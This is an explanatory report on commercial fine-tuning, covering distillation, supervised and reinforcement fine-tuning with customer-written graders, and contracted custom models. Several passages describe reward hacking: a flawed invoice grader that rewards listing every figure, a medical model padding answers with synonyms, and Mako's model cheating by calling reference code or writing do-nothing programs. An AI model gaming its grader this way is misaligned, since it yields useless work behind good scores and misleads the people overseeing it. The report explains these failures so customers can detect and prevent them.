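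OpenAI put these steps into one product in October 2024. According to OpenAI's *Model Distillation in the API* (2024), the customer first sets up a test for the small model, then adds a setting to its requests that makes OpenAI store the large model's answers. The customer filters those answers, starts a training job on the rest, and runs the test again. Microsoft's *Stored completions* describes a similar process on Azure, which requires at least 10 stored answers, though Microsoft recommends hundreds to thousands.

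Customers should collect the larger model's answers in good time, because OpenAI keeps stored responses for 30 days by default and remaining customers can train on them only until 6 January 2027.

OpenAI's *Leveraging model distillation to fine-tune a model* (2024) tried the process on wine. Given a review of a French wine, along with its producer and region, the model had to pick the grape variety from a fixed list. On 500 reviews GPT-4o was right 81.8% of the time and GPT-4o mini 69%. OpenAI trained the small model on GPT-4o's 500 answers at default settings, then tested all three models on another random draw of 300 reviews:

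| Model | Correct out of 300 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 194 | 64.67% |
| GPT-4o mini, trained on GPT-4o's answers | 238 | 79.33% |
| GPT-4o | 239 | 79.67% |

The small model nearly matched the large one. The test slightly favors the small model, because OpenAI drew the 300 test reviews from the same collection without removing the 500 training reviews, so some may have appeared in both. OpenAI also did not remove GPT-4o's wrong answers, so nearly a fifth of the training examples named the wrong grape, even though the dataset contained the right one for every wine. A company that already has correct labels should train on those, since distillation mostly helps companies that have none. The small model can also pick up traits of the larger one that a reader would not notice in the answers, as the section on alignment research discusses.

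Contracts restrict what a customer can do with the stored answers. Under the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI gives customers ownership of the output but forbids them to use it to develop AI models that compete with its products. Customers may, however, train models that mainly classify or organize data, provided they don't distribute or sell them, and may fine-tune OpenAI's models through OpenAI's service.

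The second exception will cover very little once OpenAI closes self-serve training. After that, the ticket company could still train an open-weight model on GPT answers to sort its tickets, as long as it kept the model in-house. Neither exception covers an open-weight chatbot that it trained on GPT answers to write replies, so the chatbot would be allowed only if it did not compete with OpenAI, and the agreement does not define competing. A customer that breaks the rule can lose access to the service and also loses the agreement's usual protection against claims for indirect losses such as lost profits.

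Most commercial services have similar rules forbidding customers to train competing models on their outputs, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*, which advises checking the licence of the model that generated the data as carefully as the licence of human-written data. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) reports that OpenAI complained of distillation early in 2026 and that Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. All the major providers have since declared that distilling their models to train competitors breaks their terms. The paper also concludes from its economic analysis that a leading firm can protect its position by distilling its own model.

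### What the training teaches

Fine-tuning works well when the model can nearly do the task already. In July 2024, Anthropic reported a test in which it trained Claude 3 Haiku to moderate comments on internet forums by picking out insults, threats and explicit content. According to its *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024), accuracy rose from 81.5% to 99.6%, and each query used 85% fewer tokens. However, Anthropic published the result to advertise the service, and nobody can fine-tune that model any more.

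Fine-tuning also works well for giving an assistant a particular tone of voice. *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (2025) tested this with GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, both trained through OpenAI's service, and an open-weight model. The fine-tuned models did better with a short prompt than the untuned models did with a long, specific description of the style.

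Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, tested tone and facts on the same model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. For tone, they rewrote a chatbot's side of 1,500 conversations in ten styles, from formal to sycophantic, and trained separate models on about 500 to 700 conversations in each style. A second Gemini model then matched ten answers to the ten styles with 96.3% accuracy. For facts, they trained Gemini 1.5 Pro on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024, after the model's original training data ended. The model then answered 11% of questions about the articles correctly.

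Wu and colleagues found a similar weakness in the commercial services, but their averages conceal large differences between models and between kinds of question. These are the best results for OpenAI's models after training:

| Test | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent news, question reworded | 98% | 66% | 56% |
| Invented people, question reworded | 89% | 35% | 19% |
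| New medical guideline, applied to a patient | 54% | 36% | 30% |
| Renamed function, used in a line of code | 18% | 6% | 6% |

GPT-4o mini, then the smallest of OpenAI's current models, learned best. It answered reworded questions correctly nearly every time, so fine-tuning can teach a model to recall facts. It did much worse when it had to apply a new fact. Wu and colleagues suggest that the code test was hardest because the model had to replace a name it knew well with one it had never seen, while a new medical guideline often only changed which familiar answer it chose.

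Fine-tuning helps a model recall facts, but retrieval, or simply putting the facts in the prompt, works much better, according to a 2024 study by Ovadia and others that Zhao and colleagues cite. For their own experiments, Zhao and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly five times out of five with the facts in its prompt, so a prompt containing the facts would have avoided nearly every mistake the fine-tuned models made.

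### Poor data and hidden settings

Zhao and colleagues' follow-up experiments partly support the objection that these tests used poor training data and settings. They trained nearly 700 Gemini models on different kinds of facts in different formats. Wikipedia-style articles, the format behind the 11% result, were among the worst formats, and question-and-answer pairs were among the best. The pairs beat articles even when the test was to fill in a missing sentence in an article. Facts about a character the model was to play were no easier to learn than facts about the outside world. So the gap between learning a tone and learning facts comes largely from the amount and format of the material. The researchers estimate that a tone amounts to about five bits of information.

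Wu and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Pro on question-and-answer pairs through Google's service, and it memorized almost none of the facts about the news or invented people. Zhao and colleagues trained the same model on the same kind of pairs, which gave the highest accuracy of any format they tested. They used about 10,000 characters of training text per fact, while Wu and colleagues used one short question and answer. Zhao's team also ran the training themselves, and two of the three worked at Google. The extra text or the training settings may explain the difference, but a customer has no way to find out which.

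Customers also often have too little data. *Supervised Fine-Tuning or In-Context Learning?* (2025) trained GPT-4o on 100 examples to extract medical terms from text, partly because of OpenAI's advice and partly because of the budget. The older, smaller model in the comparison had more than 1,000.

The settings are obscure. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) notes that OpenAI was still not naming its training method in June 2025, and the researchers who studied tone of voice found no explanation of the learning-rate multiplier in OpenAI's documentation. Wu and colleagues tried other batch sizes and learning rates on a small scale and saw no improvement. The only other settings the two services let them change were the number of epochs and, at Google, the adapter size.

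A customer can also use only the training methods the provider offers, and results on open-weight models suggest that this can lead to worse performance. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a method from MIT researchers in which expert examples guide the model's learning from its own responses. On a tool-use test, the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9% untrained, 63.2% after ordinary supervised fine-tuning and 70.6% with the newer method. Someone training an open-weight model can switch methods by changing the code, but a customer of a closed service has to wait for the provider to add one.

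Better data does not solve everything, though. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell steadily as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though they increased the training text and the epochs in proportion. Numbers were harder to learn than categories, and the wrong answers were usually plausible. For example, one model gave 912 donors when the right number was 578. The models were also poor at using a learned fact as one step in a longer argument, even after training on examples of this. A company could reasonably train a model on a couple of dozen facts that never change, written as questions and answers, but it should keep its price list in a document that the model can look up.

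## Reinforcement fine-tuning with customer-written graders

Supervised and preference fine-tuning both start from existing answers, but reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) needs only a way to check the model's answers. The customer supplies prompts and a grader, which is a program or a second model that scores answers, and the provider trains the model to produce answers that score higher. This suits tasks where good answers are hard to write but easy to check. For example, an accounts clerk might struggle to write down every step of working out what is due on a messy invoice, but can see at once whether the model's figure matches the amount the company paid. OpenAI and Microsoft offer RFT only for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer.

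### The training loop

A training record looks like one for supervised fine-tuning with the answer taken out of the conversation. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* requires each record to end with the user's message. The correct answer goes into a separate field that the grader can read:

```json
{"messages": [{"role": "user", "content": "Give the total due as JSON. Goods 1200.00, tax 240.00, total 1440.00."}], "total": "1440.00"}
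```

The customer uploads a training file, a validation file and the grader. As OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes it, the provider then repeats three steps:

1. The model answers the same prompt several times, with fresh reasoning each time. The answers differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random.
2. The grader gives each answer a score, usually between 0 and 1.
3. The provider adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers, and the reasoning that led to them, become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

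Reinforcement fine-tuning takes far more computation than supervised fine-tuning because the model has to generate the answers it is trained on. The token counts in OpenAI's sample job record imply that the model generated about 500 answers in one training step, averaging 3,330 reasoning tokens each. That step took 12 minutes, and the job had 20 steps.

The underlying method is the policy gradient ("policy" is the field's word for a model's way of choosing outputs). For one prompt with G sampled answers, the basic form is:

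change in weights = learning rate × (1/G) × sum over the answers of (score − average score) × ∇ log p(answer)

Here log p(answer) is the same sum of token log probabilities as in supervised fine-tuning, and it includes the reasoning tokens. Moving the weights in the direction ∇ log p(answer) makes that answer more likely. Supervised fine-tuning is the special case in which there is one answer, written by the customer, and the factor multiplying the gradient is always 1.

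Subtracting the average matters because a score means little by itself. A score of 0.6 is good if the other answers got 0.2 and poor if they got 0.9. With the subtraction, training makes the 0.6 answer more likely in the first case and less likely in the second. If every answer to a prompt gets the same score, all the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

An older algorithm, PPO, trains a separate model called a critic to estimate what score to expect. GRPO, a 2024 method, uses the group's average score instead, so it doesn't need a critic, as *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems* (2026) explains. According to *Dynamic Important Example Mining for Reinforcement Finetuning* (2026), GRPO is now the foundation of many reinforcement fine-tuning pipelines. Researchers often add a penalty for moving too far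 from the starting model. *Obstruction reasoning for robotic grasping* (2025), for example, combines the formula above with such a penalty.

Providers disclose much less about their own versions. OpenAI says that it samples several answers per prompt and applies "policy-gradient updates", but doesn't name the algorithm. A customer can set the reasoning effort, the number of epochs, how often to run the validation file, and a "compute multiplier", which scales how much the model explores. If the customer leaves a setting on automatic, Microsoft uses its own rules to pick a value based on the training data. *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, a forum post about the launch, pointed out that no standard benchmarks existed for such services and that OpenAI had an incentive to make its version cheaper even if quality suffered. A customer with a disappointing result therefore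 can't tell whether the data, the grader or the provider's algorithm caused it.

### Types of grader

OpenAI and Microsoft offer nearly the same set. The limits below come from OpenAI's *Graders*.

| Grader | How it scores | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 if the answer equals the reference, or contains it, depending on the setting; otherwise 0 | No partial credit |
| Text similarity | A number for how closely the wording matches a reference answer | Measures wording, so a wrong answer can score well |
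| Model as judge | A second language model scores the answer by the customer's written instructions | Adds token charges; scores can vary from run to run |
| Custom code | A Python function written by the customer returns a number | 256 kB of code, two minutes, 2 GB of memory, no network access |
| Weighted combination | A formula over the scores of other graders | One combination cannot contain another |

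Microsoft (2026) advises customers to use the simplest grader that works and to prefer code or exact matching over a model grader. Code and exact matching always give the same answer the same score. Model graders suit open-ended output such as summaries. OpenAI recommends testing a model grader before training by checking that it ranks a set of answers in the same order as experts did.

Bugs in a grader are easy to miss. If the Python function crashes, or the judge returns something other than a number, OpenAI records a score of 0, the same score a bad answer would get. Microsoft warns that if the grader looks for a field called "capital" but the field is named "reference_answer" in the data, the job may fail silently or score answers wrongly.

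Amazon says Bedrock instead runs the customer's scoring function on Lambda, Amazon's service for running small programs. OpenAI is retiring its graders along with its fine-tuning service, but customers keep their code and the judge's instructions and can adapt them for another provider.

### Letting the model use tools during training

Many companies want to train agents, which are models that call tools such as a search engine or a billing system and act on the results. In the service that OpenAI opened in May 2025, a grader could inspect the tool calls a model wrote, but the model could not run the tools and continue from the results.

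Later in 2025 OpenAI added a version called Agent RFT, which Hang and Zhou (2025) of its fine-tuning team presented in *Agent Reinforcement Fine Tuning*. The customer puts its tools on a server that OpenAI can reach over the internet, and the model calls them while it works on each training prompt. The grader can run on the customer's server too. OpenAI attaches the same identifier to every tool call and the final answer in an attempt, so the customer can reconstruct what the model did and score the whole attempt. Hang and Zhou said this was the first time OpenAI had let its models interact with the outside world during training. Customers had to ask their account director for access.

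The update treats tool calls like any other tokens, so an early search that led to a good final answer becomes more likely. Customers can also set a limit on tool calls. According to Zi and Hang's *Fine Tuning the Enterprise*, OpenAI cuts off and penalizes an attempt that exceeds the limit, and the model learns to stay within it, often without losing accuracy.

The customer does much more of the engineering in this version. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, ran a separate virtual machine for every attempt so that one attempt's commands could not affect another's files. Microsoft advises setting timeouts and rate limits, and including every tool that the model's decisions depend on. If a model can escalate a case but can't check whether the recipient is available, it can't learn when escalating makes sense. Customers can substitute fake versions of tools that are too dangerous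 to run in training, such as one that issues refunds. Hang said these work well for teaching a model to write correct calls but poorly for teaching it to reason about the results.

As of its most recent documentation, Microsoft offered graders on a customer's server only in a private preview.

### Scoring an invoice

Suppose a company wants the total due from each invoice, in JSON so that its accounting software can read it. The right figure matters more than the format, so it weights them 0.8 and 0.2 in a short Python grader:

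```python
import json

def grade(sample, item):
    text = sample["output_text"]
    correct = 1.0 if item["total"] in text else 0.0
    try:
        format_ok = 1.0 if set(json.loads(text)) == {"total"} else 0.0
    except (ValueError, TypeError):
        format_ok = 0.0
    return 0.8 * correct + 0.2 * format_ok
```

The model answers the invoice from the sample record four times:

| Sampled answer | Correct | Format | Score | Score minus average |
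|---|---|---|---|---|
| `{"total": "1440.00"}` | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| `The total due is 1440.00.` | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| `{"total": "1200.00"}` | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| `I need the tax rate first.` | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | −0.5 |

The average is 0.5. The update makes the top two answers more likely, the best one most strongly, and the other two less likely. The second answer becomes more likely despite its format because the other three were worse on average. Once the model improves and the average rises to, say, 0.9, updates will make the same answer less likely.

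This grader has a flaw. The line that sets `correct` checks only whether the right figure appears somewhere in the answer. Sooner or later the model may produce this:

`{"total": "1200.00, 240.00, 1440.00"}`

The answer is useless to the accounting software, but it contains 1440.00 and is valid JSON with the right field, so it scores 1.0.

Suppose the model names a single figure and gets it right on 60% of invoices. Its average score is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. A right answer scores about 0.32 above that average and a wrong one about 0.48 below it, so over many invoices the differences roughly cancel out. Listing every figure scores about 0.32 above the average each time, so training will steadily push the model toward listing figures. The average score will rise toward 1 as the output gets worse, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

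The company can fix the grader in several ways, and should probably use all of them.

- It can compare the value in the "total" field with the reference and require them to be equal. The list then scores 0.2, well below an honest attempt.
- It can add a second grader that checks whether the field holds exactly one number, and multiply the whole score by the result. The list then scores 0. The multiplication also lets the company remove the 0.2 that a well-formed but empty answer would otherwise earn.
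- It can give partial credit by asking for the goods, tax and total and counting the share that are right. Two correct figures out of three then score 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 = 0.73. On a hard invoice where no sampled answer gets all three right, an all-or-nothing grader would give every well-formatted answer 0.2, and the model would learn nothing from it.
- It can keep a hidden test: a set of invoices that stay out of training and that a person checks, or at least a different grader.

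The hidden test needs a different scoring method from the one used in training. Microsoft describes a large gap between training and validation scores as a sign of reward hacking, but the provider scores the validation file with the same grader. In this example, listing every figure would earn a high score on any invoice, so both scores would rise together.

Other researchers build rewards in a similar way. In *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), they trained a model to put pieces in their correct positions, with one reward for the share placed correctly, another for placing them all correctly, and a third for following the output format.

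### Exploited graders in practice

OpenAI ran into this problem in its own demonstration, *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025). The task was to read a medical case and reply with exactly one phrase, such as the diagnosis. OpenAI began with a grader based on text similarity, and the scores did not improve. The grader measured meaning poorly. It gave "hypopituitarism" a score of 0.48 when the correct answer was "pituitary adenoma", a different condition.

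OpenAI then had GPT-4.1 grade the answers, adding 0.15 for wording identical to the reference, 0.35 for a synonym, 0.35 for the same family of disease and 0.15 for some shared words. Scores rose by as much as 20 to 30 percentage points, but the model being trained had started padding its answers with synonyms, doses and whole treatment plans, which gave it more chances to match. When the right answer was "aspirin", it wrote out the dose and added nitroglycerin.

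For the third grader, OpenAI had the judge place each answer on one of six levels, from "exact concept" to "unrelated", so that answers could no longer accumulate points. Clinical meaning counted for 90% of the score and wording for 10%. The instructions included worked examples, such as "beta-thalassemia minor" for "beta-thalassemia major", which scores 0.488 because it is a different disease in the right family. This mostly worked, though some long answers reappeared.

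Mako, a company that builds agents to write fast code for graphics chips, had a harder time. Early in training, its model found seven ways to cheat, according to Zi and Hang. These included calling the reference code it was supposed to replace and writing programs that did nothing. Mako's staff found the tricks by reading the model's attempts. They then told the judge to give each trick a zero and added code analysis to check that the new program existed and would run.

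Customers usually have to find loopholes by reading outputs, because the training scores will look good. For reinforcement jobs, OpenAI keeps the three checkpoints with the highest validation scores rather than the last three. If the grader has a loophole, those checkpoints are likely to be the ones that exploit it most, and the customer may no longer have an earlier one that doesn't. Pausing the job now and then avoids this, since each pause saves a usable copy.

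A bad grader can also damage the model's behavior outside the task. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers used an internal version of OpenAI's service with graders designed to reward insecure code and false advice. This report discusses alignment research of this kind later.

### Which tasks suit it

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* lists three kinds of tasks that worked for early customers: writing code that must pass tests, extracting facts into a fixed format, and applying complicated rules, such as those in tax or content moderation. A grader can score answers to all three without a person's help.

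Careful experts should also agree on the answer. OpenAI suggests giving several experts the same instructions and information as the model and checking whether they independently reach the same result. If they don't, the reference answers are partly a matter of opinion, and the model will learn noise. Ambience, which makes software for doctors, trained a model to choose the right billing code for a diagnosis from about 70,000 options. Zi said the model's score could not approach 100% because even human experts disagree on some cases.

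The starting model should succeed sometimes but not always. If it always fails or always succeeds, every sampled answer gets the same score, so none differs from the average and the model has nothing to learn from. The customer should therefore measure the starting model first. Microsoft suggests using 10 to 100 examples and doing some work on the prompt. Hang and Zhou add a more exact test: the best of several answers to the same prompt should improve as the model makes more attempts. Otherwise more sampling won't find anything worth reinforcing.

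Lucky guesses also make the grades less useful for training, because the update rewards whatever reasoning came before the right answer. The company that sorts support tickets into billing, login and shipping would be right a third of the time by guessing, so its task is a bad fit. It could make lucky guesses rarer by splitting the three groups into thirty. If one answer is much more common than the others, the model may also learn to give it every time, so OpenAI recommends balancing the data or giving rare cases more weight.

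OpenAI's guide mentions style among the goals a grader can capture, while Microsoft says the method does not suit style or tone and recommends prompting or supervised fine-tuning instead. Hang and Zhou side with Microsoft, saying that grading should not require taste. A judge model can score friendliness, but padded, gushing replies may be the easiest way to get a high score.

The advice on partial credit is less consistent. InfoQ's *OpenAI at QCon AI NYC* (2025) quotes Hang as saying that "continuous rewards work better than binary rewards", and OpenAI's guides agree. But Cosine, which builds coding agents for large companies, found the opposite at first. Hang and Zhou report that when its grader gave some points for trying, the model worked on coding style and tone. Cosine then gave no points unless the code passed its tests. Many answers scored zero, so it used larger batches and more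 computation to ensure that each batch had some successes. Only code that passed could earn extra points for style and for the model checking its own work.

The two findings are consistent. Partial credit helps when it measures progress on the task itself, such as two correct figures out of three, but does harm when it rewards something easier, such as neat formatting, that the model can produce without doing the task. The invoice grader has a small version of this problem in its 0.2 for format, which is a good reason to award that credit only when at least one figure is right.

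### How much it improves results

OpenAI's medical demonstration is unusually complete because the company published the code and all the scores. It trained o4-mini on 100 cases for five epochs and tested it three times on 100 others. The average score rose from 0.667 to 0.719. The larger o3 scored 0.678 without fine-tuning.

The size of the improvement is doubtful. OpenAI measured it with the same judge it had used in training, and says the older grader, based on wording, showed little improvement. In OpenAI's chart of individual scores from one run, 46 of the starting model's answers fall into the top two of ten score bands, compared with only 39 of the fine-tuned model's, which is hard to reconcile with a higher average. The fine-tuned model also used 1,820 reasoning tokens per question instead of 424, so each answer is slower and costs more.

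In a demonstration with tools, Zi and Hang adapted FinQA, a set of questions about company financial reports, by making the model find the right report among about 2,800 documents with at most ten tool calls. Over about 50 training steps, the validation score rose from 0.53 to 0.65, while the model used fewer reasoning tokens, rather than more, and made fewer tool calls. They used a model to grade the answers, even though these were numbers, because a strict comparison would have penalized differences in units or formatting.

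Most customer results come from OpenAI. The table lists those that Hang, Zi and Zhou presented in their 2025 talks, and VentureBeat's *You can now fine-tune your enterprise's own version of OpenAI's o4-mini* reports those OpenAI published when it launched the service.

| Customer | Task | Training data | Gain, as published by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition | Choosing which files to edit | About 100 examples | 5 points |
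| Cognition | The same | About 1,000 examples | 10 points |
| Qodo | Answering questions about large codebases | About 1,000 question-and-answer pairs | 6% |
| Mako | Writing fast code for graphics chips | About 100 prompts | 72% better than the previous best, taking the best of three attempts |
| Ambience | Medical billing codes | Not given | 5 points, with responses 18% faster |
| Rogo | Financial analysis with citations | Not given | 21% better at backing answers with evidence |
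| Accordance AI (at launch) | Tax analysis | Not given | 39% better accuracy |
| Harvey (at launch) | Extracting legal citations | Not given | 20% better F1, a measure that combines missed and wrong items |

OpenAI chose these examples while selling the service, and gave no starting scores for them. A 39% improvement could mean a rise from 50% to 70% or from 10% to 14%. The Mako figure also depends partly on picking the best of three attempts, which would have helped the untrained model too. Cognition's pair of results is the most useful, because it shows that the gain doubled with ten times as much data.

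Several customers also got faster agents. Cognition's model learned to make many tool calls at once, which cut its usual eight to ten rounds to four. In Qodo's system, GPT-5 occasionally made more than 15 tool calls for one question before training, but mostly made two to four afterward. Training largely eliminated cases in which Cosine's agent needed more than 100 messages to finish a task.

An independent test was less favorable. Jesson, in *Is OpenAI's Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) Worth It?*, compared reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini with supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 mini for TensorZero, a company that makes open-source tools for running and improving language models:

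| Task | Data for reinforcement | Result of reinforcement | Comparison with supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting names from news text | 10 examples | Better than untrained o4-mini | Supervised training on a larger set did better still |
| Working in a computer terminal | 2 conversations, 17 model responses | Clearly better | Supervised training made its model worse |
| Retail customer service | 2 conversations, 23 model responses | Worse than untrained o4-mini | Supervised training did better |

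The training sets were tiny, so the test provides little evidence of what the method can do with a few hundred examples. Jesson could not use more because OpenAI's automatic screening rejected the full datasets. These were standard public benchmarks, and Jesson saw no real policy violations in them. Repeated runs might have explained the drop in customer service, but they were too expensive. The result on names is still relevant to the invoice company, whose task is similar. If the company already has thousands of invoices with the right figures, it should try supervised fine-tuning first.

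Researchers who run the training themselves have reported larger gains. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) trained the model Ling-3.0-Flash to build small applications. The model passed 9.05% of tests before this training, 26.85% after supervised fine-tuning and 41.25% after reinforcement learning. Performance improved in five of six categories but fell from 31.58% to 24.14% in the sixth, tools. A customer who scores each type of request separately can catch a loss like this, which an average can hide.

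The grader can account for much of the gain. In *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026), the small model Qwen3-4B went from 2.73 to 3.25 on the main measure when a judge with general instructions scored its work, and to 3.87 when the judge had a specific rubric. These results come from small models on the researchers' own machines, so customers of a closed service are unlikely to get the same numbers. Still, writing a detailed rubric costs little compared with a training run.

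Reinforcement adds least where examples are plentiful. *AgentCPM-GUI* (2025) trained a model to operate phone apps, first on examples and then by reinforcement. Reinforcement helped considerably on the harder test sets, but on two others, where the training data was large and varied, the model trained only on examples was as good or slightly better.

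## Custom models built under contract

A customer of a self-serve service controls its examples, its grader and a small number of settings. A few large customers have paid to have the developer's own researchers work on their model, and those researchers can change stages of training that self-serve customers can't. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft have all offered custom models in some form. Microsoft was expanding its program in November 2026, while OpenAI was closing its self-serve service.

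### What the developer's staff can change

Training a language model begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of raw text. Mid-training continues this on a smaller, more carefully chosen body of text. Post-training, which includes safety training, then turns the model into an assistant. Self-serve fine-tuning usually starts from the finished model.

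Mid-training helps mainly with knowledge. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict only the tokens of the example answers, but mid-training uses every token of a document, so a law firm can use its archive without first turning it into questions and answers. The firm needs a large archive, though. Zhao and colleagues found that plain articles were among the worst formats for teaching facts, at least in the amounts they used.

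Training on raw text also tends to make a model go back to continuing documents instead of holding a conversation. The developer therefore has to repeat at least part of post-training afterwards, which few customers could do themselves. During this step, the developer can use the choices of the client's experts to train a reward model, the second model in the older kind of preference training. A reward model trained on tax lawyers' choices should favor different answers from one trained on the general public's.

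The contract may also settle who else can use the resulting model and how much the client must spend. When OpenAI announced its program in November 2023, it promised each organization exclusive access to its custom model and warned that the program would be very limited and expensive. Microsoft limited the public preview of Copilot Tuning, a service for tuning the assistants in its office software, to organizations with at least 5,000 Copilot licences. At the $30 per user per month that Microsoft charged when it launched Copilot for businesses, 5,000 licences would cost $1.8 million a year before any discount.

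### OpenAI's Custom Models program

OpenAI widened its custom models program in April 2024 and split it into two levels, which *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) describes. By then OpenAI had met with dozens of interested customers, while thousands of organizations were using its self-serve service.

In assisted fine-tuning, the lower level of service, OpenAI's engineers work with the client to tune a finished model. They can use settings and adapter methods that the self-serve service doesn't offer, and they help the client prepare data and build tests. OpenAI did this for SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company that wanted GPT-4 to handle customer service conversations in Korean. OpenAI reported that within weeks, the quality of conversation summaries rose by 35%, the accuracy of recognizing what a caller wanted rose by 33%,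 and satisfaction scores rose from 3.6 to 4.5 out of 5. These gains are relative to GPT-4 before tuning, so they don't measure how much OpenAI's help added beyond what SK Telecom could have achieved with self-serve fine-tuning.

The higher level of customization is a custom-trained model, for clients with millions of examples or billions of tokens of their own data. OpenAI's example is Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers and wanted a model that knew American case law. Harvey had already tried prompts, retrieval and ordinary fine-tuning. It then supplied the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of text, and OpenAI changed every step of training, from mid-training on legal text to post-training with feedback from attorneys.

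OpenAI describes this level as training a model "from scratch", but 10 billion tokens of case law is no more than about a thousandth of the tens of trillions of tokens used to train a leading model. OpenAI presumably started with a partly trained model of its own and continued training it on the case law.

The custom model OpenAI built for Harvey gave 83% more factual responses, and attorneys preferred its answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time. That preference suggests a real improvement, but OpenAI didn't give the number of attorneys or questions. It also left out the starting rate for factual responses, so the 83% means little. The published comparison is with GPT-4 alone, though a comparison with GPT-4 using Harvey's best prompts and retrieval would have been more relevant to Harvey.

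The advantage from custom training may not have lasted long. In May 2025, Harvey said it would add Anthropic's and Google's models to its product because seven general models now beat the version of its own system that it had first tested on its legal benchmark less than a year earlier. That system included more than the case-law model, so the comparison doesn't directly test the custom training.

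OpenAI's May 2026 notice about winding down fine-tuning refers to the self-serve platform and doesn't mention custom models, so a company with a large budget could reasonably still ask OpenAI for one.

### Anthropic's custom models

In August 2023, SK Telecom invested $100 million in Anthropic, and the two agreed to develop a version of Claude for phone companies that would work in Korean, English, German, Japanese, Arabic and Spanish. OpenAI and Anthropic were both customizing models for SK Telecom at around the same time, and exclusive access to one custom model evidently did not stop it from buying another elsewhere.

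In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies. Anthropic said these models refused less often with classified material and were better at reading intelligence and defense documents. Here the developer loosened some of its own restrictions for approved customers. It can do this selectively and test the result, unlike a customer who accidentally weakens refusals with a self-serve fine-tuning job.

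### Amazon Nova Forge

Amazon Web Services introduced Nova Forge in December 2025. It lets companies build their own versions of Amazon's Nova models from proprietary data and training checkpoints, according to CIO's *Microsoft’s Frontier Tuning aims to teach AI how enterprises work* (2026). The checkpoints are copies of Nova that Amazon saved partway through its own training, whereas OpenAI and Microsoft save theirs during a customer's fine-tuning job. A client can therefore start customizing Nova from a point before post-training or even before mid-training.

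This gives the client some of what Harvey got, but the client does more of the work itself. It can also mix its own data with data that Amazon selected for training Nova, which helps the model keep general skills it might forget if trained only on the client's documents. A client that starts from an early checkpoint has to take the model through the later training stages, including safety training.

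Nova Forge's future is less certain than it was at launch. eWEEK reported in July 2026 that Amazon was continuing the program while withdrawing or neglecting several Nova models. At its annual conference in early December, however, Amazon highlighted a different model, Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion weights that anyone can download. *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026) quotes Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, inviting companies to fine-tune Ergo and build it into their products. A company with the staff to use Nova Forge probably also has the staff to train Ergo, and could then keep the weights. Before signing up for Nova Forge, a company should ask how long Amazon will support the Nova model it would start from.

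### Microsoft Frontier Tuning

Frontier Tuning, which Microsoft announced on 2 June 2026, uses reinforcement learning to train a model on a company's own way of working. Microsoft mostly applies it to its in-house MAI models. The first MAI reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, has about a trillion weights, of which 35 billion are active for any one token. The Decoder's *Build 2026* (2026) placed it roughly level with DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on the published benchmarks, so clients were starting from a good model that was some way behind the best.

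The main component is a reinforcement learning environment, a practice version of the client's workplace. It contains the client's documents, terms and procedures, and simulated copies of the tools its staff use. In *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Suleyman (2026) says the most valuable data is a record of real work: the steps an agent took, the decisions it made and the actions that followed. Suleyman heads Microsoft AI, the division that makes the models.

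Take a company that wants an agent to handle employees' requests to move to another office. Going by the description in Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026), the project would run roughly like this:

1. Microsoft's engineers and the client choose the task and decide what counts as success, such as the right form, the right approver and a relocation payment within policy.
2. They build the environment from old requests, the relocation policy and simulated versions of the personnel and payroll systems.
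3. The model attempts many requests there. It can approve a payment of $50,000 by mistake without anyone receiving the money.
4. The system scores the attempts and trains the model on the scores, as in other reinforcement fine-tuning.
5. The engineers deliver an agent that staff can use in Microsoft's office software.

OpenAI's Agent RFT used the same kind of training, but the customer had to host its own tools and write the grader. Most of the difficulty is in that work, and Microsoft's engineers do much of it.

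Along with the model's weights, Microsoft gives the client "skills", the logic that coordinates the agent's steps, and a harness, the software that gives the model its information and tools. The finished system can try several models from Microsoft AI and OpenAI on a request and look for the best path. If results improve, the client therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from training the MAI model and how much came from better software or an OpenAI model.

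Microsoft also says the system continues to learn from every interaction. Bersin (2026), in *The Enormous Potential For Microsoft Frontier Fine Tuning*, describes users or administrators switching on a learning agent that collects feedback on how useful each action was. Bersin's company is an early client and sells its own product through the service, so he has reason to be enthusiastic. With continuous learning, the agent a client tested in June may behave differently in September, so the client would need to repeat its tests on a schedule. Staff who approve of quick answers could also train the agent to skip checks.

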